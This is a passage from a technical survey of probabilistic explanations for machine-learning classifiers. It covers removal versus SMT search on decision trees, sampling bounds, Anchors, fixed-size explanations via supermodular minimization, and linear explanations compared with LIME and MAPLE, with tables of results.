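| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 | Subset-minimal at 0.95 | Subset-minimal at 0.90 |
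|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *adult* | 1,241 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| *dermatology* | 71 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 99.3% | 100% |
| *kr-vs-kp* | 231 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 100% | 99.0% |
| *letter* | 3,261 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 100% | 100% |
| *soybean* | 219 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 100% | 98.5% |
| *spambase* | 141 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 100% | 100% |
| *texture* | 257 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 100% | 100% |

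How much a lower threshold shortens explanations depends on the dataset. On *spambase*, which contains features of e-mails, a threshold of 0.95 halved their length, while on *letter* it removed only 0.2 features on average.

Removal took 0.01 seconds or less on average, compared with 0.35 to 18 seconds for the SMT search. The difference is greatest for instances whose logical explanations have more than seven features, which Izza and colleagues examined separately. For the 361 such instances in *letter*, the search took 220 seconds on average at δ = 0.95 and removal took 0.01 seconds, yet both gave explanations averaging 8.7 features. For *kr-vs-kp*, the search's explanations are supposed to be the smallest, but they averaged 7.8 features against 7.5 for removal, so either a figure is wrong or the two averages cover different instances.

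In their 2023 paper, Izza and colleagues state that 99.8% of the locally minimal explanations for decision trees were subset-minimal. This matches the average over the seven datasets at δ = 0.95, but the average at δ = 0.90 is 99.1%. The 2022 experiments also covered decision diagrams on six datasets, where at least 94.6% of the locally minimal explanations were subset-minimal in every setting.

### Why local minimality was usually enough

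The exceptions surround the instance in the eleven-feature classifier, where removal keeps every feature although one is enough. A tree can represent this only if it has a path that separates the instance from each of its neighbours. Learning methods rarely build such paths because they usually need several training records to justify a split.

A locally minimal explanation fails to be subset-minimal only if the precision falls below the threshold as we add features to a smaller explanation, and then recovers. This can happen, but averaged over all inputs, fixing a feature never lowers the precision, so rises should be more typical. Explanations with few features also leave fewer chances for such a fall. For instance, a locally minimal explanation with two features can fail to be subset-minimal only if the empty set meets the threshold. Starting with the features whose removal lowers the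 precision least probably avoids some bad results.

Removal did not always produce a subset-minimal explanation, but its explanations were only slightly longer than those from the SMT search. On *adult* at δ = 0.90, where the share of subset-minimal explanations was lowest, removal left 5.8 features on average and the SMT search left 5.6.

These reasons apply less to other models. A neural network can react to small changes in many inputs at once, and its explanations start from more features. An explanation with 30 pixels has about a billion subsets, so checking them all is impractical when each check needs a separate estimate. The 2023 experiments on forests and networks report no such check. The results for trees also do not cover thresholds well below 0.9 or dependent features, which can make removal stop too early even for a very simple classifier.

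### Random forests and binarized networks

A random forest classifies by a vote of many decision trees, so a path through one tree no longer determines the class, and exact counting becomes impractical. For forests, Izza and colleagues still remove features one at a time, but they estimate each precision by drawing random completions and recording how often the prediction stays the same. They start from an abductive explanation and also use sampling to order the features.

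At a threshold of 0.95, this reduced the average explanation length across 17 datasets from 8.4 to 4.0 features. Nine of the datasets illustrate the range of results.

| Dataset | Features | Abductive explanation | Probabilistic explanation | Average precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ionosphere* | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 0.96 | 6.6 |
| *soybean* | 35 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 0.97 | 4.1 |
| *german* | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.97 | 5.4 |
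| *twonorm* | 20 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 0.97 | 1.4 |
| *agaricus* | 22 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 3.8 |
| *segmentation* | 19 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| *recidivism* | 15 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 0.97 | 1.8 |
| *parity5+5* | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| *adult* | 12 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

The small gain on *parity5+5* is expected, because the parity of several bits changes whenever one of them does, so freeing even one relevant bit lowers the precision to ½. The large gain on *ionosphere* is harder to judge, because the results don't include the share of all inputs in the predicted class. If a forest puts 90% of the feature space in one class, three features that raise the precision to 0.96 explain little.

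The starting point can also affect explanation length. A second run started from every feature that occurs in at least one abductive explanation and used a different removal order. The final lengths were mostly similar, but the average rose from 4.4 to 8.1 features on *twonorm* and from 3.2 to 5.0 on *adult*. One locally minimal explanation can therefore be nearly twice as long as another at the same threshold.

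The networks in the study are *binarized*, meaning that their weights and the outputs of their inner neurons take only the values −1 and 1. A solver can handle such a network as a set of logical constraints. Seven of the networks each distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white images. At a threshold of 0.99, their average explanation size fell from 19–30 pixels to 9–13, depending on the network. The reduction was largest for 0 and 8, from 28.8 pixels to 10.1, and smallest for 2 and 6, from 18.6 to 12.0.

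Average times for these reductions ranged from 28 to 345 seconds, compared with about half a second for the logical explanations. For the digits 0 and 8, 11 of 100 runs exceeded the time limit. The networks are also unusually easy to explain, since explanations for the ordinary networks that Ignatiev and colleagues tested in 2018 contained about 500 pixels.

For the networks, the program used an approximate counter instead of sampling. The counter estimates how many completions are in the instance's class, to within a chosen factor 1 + ε and with a chosen probability. Izza and colleagues call this a stronger guarantee than an error of plus or minus ε, but the two are nearly the same for precisions close to 1. Counting the exceptions instead would make better use of the method. If the true exception rate is 0.01, a factor of 1.1 would place the precision between 0.989 and 0.991.

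### How many samples a test needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number N of random completions that are enough to estimate a precision to within ε, except with probability α:

> N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this gives ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 samples. The number falls to 738 for an error of 0.05 and rises to about 1.8 million for an error of 0.001.

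Removal tests each feature once per pass, and any of these tests can go wrong, so Izza and colleagues divide α by the number of features, m. With 35 features, each test then needs about 36,200 samples, and the whole pass about 1.3 million. This guarantees, with probability 1 − α, that the explanation has a precision of at least δ − ε. It doesn't guarantee minimality, because an estimate that is slightly too low can make the program keep an unnecessary feature.

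The test is unreliable when the true precision is close to δ. Distinguishing a precision of 0.9501 from a threshold of 0.95 requires an error below 0.0001, which takes about 184 million samples. If the precision equals δ exactly, no number of samples is enough, and the test accepts the set about half the time. Such ties can easily occur with simple classifiers. For x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1,1,1) and δ = 0.75, the set {2} has precision exactly 0.75, so two people who run the same program may get different explanations.

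### Drawing the threshold at random

For linear models under the uniform distribution, Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid such close calls by not using δ itself. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a threshold δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε.
2. Rank the features by their scores.
3. Use binary search to find the smallest number of top features whose sampled precision reaches δ*.
4. Return this set together with δ*.

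A precision is unlikely to be very close to a threshold drawn at random. In an example with five features, the top feature alone has precision 1/2, so a sampled test at δ = 0.5 is about equally likely to pass or fail. If we instead draw δ* at random between 0.4 and 0.6, it falls within 0.001 of 1/2 with a probability of only 1%. Two runs can still give different explanations, since {1} is the smallest for δ* up to 0.5 and {1,3} is the smallest above that, but each is almost certainly correct for its own threshold.

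The running time is proportional to d/(ε²γ²), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features, ε is the tolerance and γ controls the risk of failure. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the formula in the algorithm gives about 300 million samples for each of the nine steps of the search. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that this setting takes a lot of computation, and they name reducing it as a goal for future work. Most of the computation is due to γ, because a smaller risk requires each estimate to be more accurate, here to within about 0.0001.

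The proof bounds the risk as if the search chose the sets it tests independently of δ*. But binary search usually ends by comparing δ* with the precisions just above and below it. If many sets have almost the same precision, a close comparison is hard to avoid, and the result may be slightly too large or too small. This matters little if the last feature in the set raised the precision, because the set is then still the smallest explanation for a threshold very close to δ*.

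### Anchors as the earlier heuristic

Anchors, the best-known method that works with a precision threshold, is older than all of these algorithms. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published its current form in 2018. The method starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step, a *beam search* keeps the few candidate rules with the most promising sampled precision. The method doesn't guarantee that the final rule is minimal in any of the three senses.

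Adding features to an empty rule can succeed where removing them from a full one fails. In the eleven-feature classifier at δ = 0.99, addition finds {11} in its first step, while removal keeps all eleven features. Addition has trouble with parity, where no single feature raises the precision above ½, so the search has no basis for choosing which feature to add first.

Izza and colleagues ran the anchor software on their seven decision trees with its usual target precision of 0.95. Even when the data were uniformly distributed, as they were for measuring precision, only the anchors for *kr-vs-kp* reached the target on average. Those anchors averaged 3.6 features and a precision of 0.973, compared with 4.0 features and 0.981 for removal. On *texture*, the anchors' average precision was 0.316. On *spambase*, anchors averaged 28 features and a precision of 0.653, with a running time of 14 minutes,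 whereas removal averaged 3.8 features and a precision of 0.965, with a running time of 0.01 seconds.

Removal had the advantage of calculating precisions from the tree itself. But sampling alone doesn't explain the gap, because removal with sampled precisions gave explanations of 2.6 features with a precision of 0.93 on *spambase* at δ = 0.90, in about a second. The way the software generates its samples may explain part of the gap, since Izza and colleagues note that the samples can lie outside the distribution it is given.

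They also criticise anchors for including many features that the instance's path doesn't test, up to 86% on *spambase*. This is weaker evidence, because such features can be good explanations. In the tree that tests x₁ last, the path for (1,1,1) doesn't test feature 1, yet {1} is the smallest explanation.

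## Fixing the number of features instead of the precision

With a precision threshold, we can't know in advance how long an explanation will be. The reversed problem sets a limit k on the number of features and asks for the set that best preserves the prediction:

> choose S with at most k features so that error(S) = 1 − precision(S) is as small as possible.

Fixing the number of features suits readers with limited attention. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* cites psychological findings that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once, fewer than the seven items of Miller's rule. A bank could therefore limit its letters to four reasons.

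If the bank fixes the number of features, it can no longer promise a precision in advance. With k = 2, the classifier x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1,1,1) has an explanation with precision 1. But if a classifier outputs 1 only when ten features all equal 1, any two features have a precision of just 1/256 under the uniform distribution. The opposite prediction is then far more likely given those two features, so the bank would have to state the precision in each letter.

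Finding the set of k features with the highest precision is no easier than finding a smallest explanation at a threshold δ. A fast method for the first problem would also solve the second, because it could be run for increasing k until the best set's precision reaches δ.

### The best set may have fewer than k features

Fixing another feature can still lower precision. In *Approximating Probabilistic Explanations via Supermodular Minimization*, Bounia and Koriche use a classifier on three binary features that outputs 1 only for (0,0,0), (0,0,1) and (1,1,1). The errors at (1,1,1) are as follows, where a mistake is a completion that the classifier puts in the other class.

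| Fixed features | Completions | Mistakes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| {1} or {2} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {3} | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| any two | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 2, no pair is better than {3} alone. In the earlier eleven-feature classifier, extra features increase the error. The set {11} has an error of 0.01, and every other set of at most 10 features has a larger error. The problem therefore has to allow *at most* k features rather than require exactly k.

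If several sets tie for the highest precision, we should choose one with the fewest features. Every smaller set then has lower precision, so the chosen set is a smallest explanation, and therefore subset-minimal, when the threshold equals its precision.

### Counting mistakes

Greedy methods have well-known guarantees for monotone functions that are supermodular or submodular, but Bassan and colleagues show that precision for a single instance has none of these properties. Bounia and Koriche therefore work with the number of mistakes. For d binary features under the uniform distribution,

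> error(S) = mistakes(S) / 2^(d−|S|).

Fixing a feature removes the mistakes that differ from the instance on that feature and adds none. Fixing other features first can only reduce the number it removes. The number of mistakes is therefore a non-increasing, supermodular function of the set of fixed features.

Like the alternative condition of Izza and colleagues, the number of mistakes can favour irrelevant features if we compare sets of different sizes. Bounia and Koriche avoid this by comparing it only between sets of the same size, which have equally many completions. Their greedy removal works as follows:

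1. Start with a set I of candidate features, such as an abductive explanation.
2. Remove the feature whose removal adds the fewest mistakes, and repeat until no features are left. Store every set along the way.
3. Among the stored sets with at most k features, return the one with the lowest error.

This procedure keeps removing features when precision drops, unlike removal with a threshold. In the eleven-feature classifier, all first removals are equally bad. If the procedure starts by removing one of features 1 to 10, it keeps feature 11 until last and finds {11}. If it starts by removing feature 11, the error never falls below 1/2.

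The guarantee depends on how much the effect of fixing a feature shrinks. For each feature in I, divide the number of mistakes it removes when we fix it last by the number it removes when we fix it first. If r is the smallest of these ratios, the *curvature* is c = 1 − r. When I is an abductive explanation, the result's error is at most

> (eᵖ − 1)/p, with p = c/(1 − c),

times the lowest error of any set of at most k features from I. For the classifier on 20 features that outputs 0 when exactly one feature is 0, each feature removes one mistake whenever we fix it. The curvature is 0 and the factor is 1 (its limit as p approaches 0), so greedy removal is optimal where removal with a threshold failed completely.

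For a classifier that requires seven features all to be 1, fixing a feature removes 64 mistakes if we fix it first and one if we fix it last. The factor then exceeds 10²⁵, even though greedy removal is again optimal because all sets of the same size are equally good. Bounia and Koriche state that p is always below 1, which would keep the factor below 1.72, but p < 1 requires c < ½, and they prove only c < 1.

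They also propose adding features greedily, which may select more than k features. The proof of the guarantee for this method compares sets of different sizes and reverses one inequality. When two sets have the same number of mistakes, the larger set has the higher error.

### Results on decision trees

Finding the best set is NP-hard for decision trees even if the set must lie inside a given abductive explanation. Bounia and Koriche compared their greedy methods with the exact search of Arenas and colleagues, which had a time limit of 30 minutes per explanation. The candidates were the features on the instance's path, and the limit was k = 7. Six of the 25 datasets they report show the range of results for greedy removal.

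| Dataset | Features on the path | Features kept | Error, greedy removal | Error, exact search | Seconds, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *patient treatment* | 8.9 | 5.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 24 |
| *wine* | 9.0 | 5.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 36 |
| *contraceptive* | 10.8 | 4.3 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 1,096 |
| *spambase* | 16.1 | 6.9 | 0.23 | no result | – |
| digits 3 and 8 | 17.9 | 6.9 | 0.38 | no result | – |
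| *farm ads* | 23.2 | 6.3 | 0.13 | no result | – |

The greedy methods always took less than 0.1 seconds. The exact search ran out of time on some instances of *contraceptive*, which explains its higher error on that dataset. On the ten datasets where the exact search always finished, the average error of greedy removal was at most 0.01 higher than that of the exact search.

The results also show that explanations of a fixed length can be imprecise. For the digits 3 and 8, seven features have an average precision of only 0.62, so a reader learns little from them.

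Some of the other figures don't match the stated limit of seven features. On *glass*, the average path has 5.4 features, so most paths would be within the limit and have no error. Yet even the exact search keeps only 2.1 features and has a reported error of 0.26. Bounia and Koriche may have used a smaller limit for short paths. They also treat every test in the tree as an independent binary feature, so their error calculations include impossible inputs, such as a person who is over 40 but not over 30.

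### Reading the explanation off an imitating tree

Another way to limit an explanation's length is to learn a decision tree that imitates the model and use the features on the instance's path as the explanation. The tree's depth then limits the number of features. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, give an algorithm that does this for any model on binary features, using only the model's outputs. A tree of depth 30 can have a billion leaves, but an instance passes through at most 30 tests, so the algorithm builds only the nodes on that instance's path.

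At each node, the algorithm chooses the feature that, when fixed, most reduces the *noise sensitivity*, averaged over the feature's two values. Noise sensitivity is the probability that the output changes if we redraw each feature with a small probability p. For example, suppose the output is the parity of two features among many, and p = 0.1. The noise sensitivity is 0.095. Fixing either of the two relevant features lowers it to 0.05, while fixing any other leaves it unchanged. Precision, which anchors use, doesn't distinguish the relevant features here, because it stays the same whichever single feature we fix.

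The guarantee holds for most instances, not for each one. Suppose we want an error of at most 0.05 for at least 90% of instances drawn uniformly at random. It is enough if the tree disagrees with the model on at most 0.25% of all inputs:

- The completions of the path's features are exactly the inputs that reach the same leaf.
- Leaves where the tree and the model disagree on more than 5% of inputs can contain at most 5% of all inputs, or the total disagreement would exceed 0.25%.
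- The tree misclassifies at most another 0.25% of instances.
- For all other instances, the error is at most 0.05.

The algorithm finally estimates the error by sampling and returns nothing if it is too high, so it can detect most of its failures.

The method avoids the hardness results because it may fail on some instances, and because its limit on length depends on the average size of the model's smallest logical explanations, not on the best set for each instance. If we follow the bounds through the proof, this polynomial limit grows with the sixth power of that average and the thirtieth power of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Bounia and Koriche consider the method mainly theoretical because the limit is so large and because real instances rarely follow the uniform distribution.

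A single tree avoids the earlier conflict in which one input matched explanations for two different classes. The explanations of instances in two different leaves give opposite values to at least one feature, so no input can satisfy both. But the path may still contain superfluous features, so the explanation need not be minimal in any of the three senses.

A guarantee on every instance requires more structure in the model. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies models in which every prediction has a logical explanation of at most k features. If the model is monotone, a classic local search finds such an explanation with one query per feature. The paper's own algorithm needs on the order of k⁸ log n queries for n features. For k = 5, k⁸ is 390,625, so this algorithm uses fewer queries than the local search only when n is very large. Without monotonicity,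 the number of queries can grow exponentially with k.

If we want one set of features for all instances, we can maximise the averaged precision with at most k features. Averaged precision never falls when we fix another feature, so we can always use all k. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* finds such a set for independent features by estimating the largest coefficients in a Fourier expansion of the model. With high probability, the set's averaged precision is within ε of the best possible. The running time depends on (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c here is the largest number of values a feature can take. For binary features with k = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹⁰. There are only 79 million sets of at most five features among 100, so the bound improves on trying every set only when there are many more than 100 features.

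### Linear functions instead of feature sets

A set of features doesn't show how strongly each feature affects the prediction or in which direction. For models that predict a number, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2025) replaced the set with a linear function in *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models*. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) extended the method to binary classifiers.

They code every feature and both classes as −1 or 1. An explanation of f(v), the model's output at the instance v, is a list of weights w, at most k of them nonzero, whose weighted sum w·v equals f(v) exactly. For example, if a bank sets a customer's interest rate at 8%, an explanation with k = 2 could be that her low debt lowers the rate by 3 points and her short credit history raises it by 11. Listing only the two features would not show that their effects partly cancel.

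The *relevance error* measures how much the model's output varies among inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance:

> relevance error(w) = E[ ¼ (f(x) − f(v))² | w·x = w·v ].

For two classes, the squared difference is 0 or 4, so this is the probability of the other class. The *fidelity error* measures how well the linear function imitates the model on all inputs:

> fidelity error(w) = E[ ¼ (w·x − f(x))² ].

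Both use a distribution centred on the instance. The probability of an input is proportional to e^(−σh), where h is the number of features on which it differs from the instance. Equivalently, each feature independently keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). This probability is ½ at σ = 0, where the distribution is uniform, and about 0.88 at σ = 2.

A larger σ gives more weight to exceptions near the instance. For the classifier that outputs 0 when exactly one of 20 features is 0, the precision of the empty set falls from 0.99998 at σ = 0 to 0.79 at σ = 2. When σ is very large, almost every draw is the instance itself, so even the empty set has precision close to 1.

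### Fitting the model to limit the relevance error

Minimising the relevance error directly is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, as it is for feature sets. The earlier proof needs an addition, because a linear function can give the same sum for the instance and for an input that differs from it on weighted features. Koriche and colleagues replace each variable that an explanation must not exploit with the parity of k + 1 copies. An explanation with k weights always leaves at least one copy free, so the parity is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

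The fidelity error is much easier to work with, because we can estimate it from a sample and minimise it by regression. It also limits the relevance error:

> relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error.

On inputs with w·x = w·v, the linear function outputs exactly f(v), so both errors measure the same difference. The relevance error is therefore at most the fidelity error divided by the probability of these inputs. They include all inputs that agree with the instance on the weighted features, which together have probability at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

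For k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.9 at σ = 2. Under the uniform distribution, a fidelity error of 0.1 therefore gives no guarantee about the relevance error. A low relevance error also doesn't imply a low fidelity error, because the function can still imitate the model badly elsewhere.

### Comparison with LIME and MAPLE

LIME and MAPLE also fit linear functions around an instance, but neither has to reproduce the prediction. Koriche and colleagues tested all methods on neural networks for 16 datasets, with ten instances each, k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. LIME failed to reproduce the network's output on all 160 instances, and MAPLE failed on 84% of them. MAPLE has no limit on explanation length and used 598 weights on average on the largest dataset, so the paper gives no relevance errors for it. The table compares both with the exact solver, which had two minutes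 per explanation.

| Dataset | Fidelity error: solver | Fidelity error: LIME | Fidelity error: MAPLE | Relevance error: solver | Relevance error: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Credit Approval* | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.284 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| *COMPAS* | 0.104 | 0.094 | 0.199 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| *Adult* | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.269 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| *Nomao* | 0.224 | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| *California Housing* | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

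LIME often imitates the model slightly better, but its relevance error was higher on 15 datasets and equal on the remaining one, with a median ratio of 1.3. The errors vary widely between instances, so a single row is weak evidence, but LIME's error was never lower. A faster method alternates gradient steps with keeping only k weights. It took at most 0.14 seconds and gave nearly the same errors as the solver.

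Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's higher relevance error to its failure to reproduce the prediction, but that failure can't be the direct cause. Adding the missing amount to LIME's constant term would make the function reproduce the prediction, but the same inputs would still share the instance's sum, so the relevance error would not change. Requiring the function to reproduce the prediction probably helps by changing which features the fit selects.

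The inputs are also unrealistic. Koriche and colleagues split each numerical attribute into four ranges and code each range as a separate feature. A real value falls in exactly one range, but with σ = 1, an attribute has exactly one range marked in only 40% of draws. *California Housing* has eight such attributes, so fewer than one draw in a thousand describes a possible house.

### What minimality means for a linear function

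Linear explanations generalise feature sets, because every nonempty set S corresponds to a linear function with the same relevance error. The weight of each feature j in S is f(v)vⱼ/|S|, so the weighted sum equals f(v) only if an input agrees with the instance on all of S.

Some linear functions can select a set of inputs that no feature set can. At (1,1,1), the weights ½, −½ and 1 give a sum of 1. The only other input with this sum is (−1,−1,1), so the explanation amounts to "x₃ = 1 and x₁ = x₂". This requires weights that cancel exactly, which fitted weights rarely do. When they don't, the relevance error equals that of the set of features with nonzero weights. The comparison with LIME therefore mainly tests which five features each method chooses. Koriche and colleagues did not include methods that search for feature sets directly, so it is unclear whether their method chooses better features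 than greedy removal.

We can call a function subset-minimal if no function that uses only a proper subset of its weighted features, with newly chosen weights, reproduces the prediction and keeps the relevance error within the limit. New weights are needed because, if we only deleted one, the rest would no longer add up to the prediction. This condition is at least as demanding as the one on proper subsets for feature sets, since every nonempty subset has a corresponding linear function.

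Koriche and colleagues limit only the number of weights and don't check minimality. Their methods used all five weights on every instance, while greedy removal often stopped short of its limit. Adding a weight never worsens the best possible fidelity error, even if fixing that feature lowers the precision. On the four datasets where they varied k from 1 to 8, the relevance error fell at every step, but this isn't guaranteed for other models.
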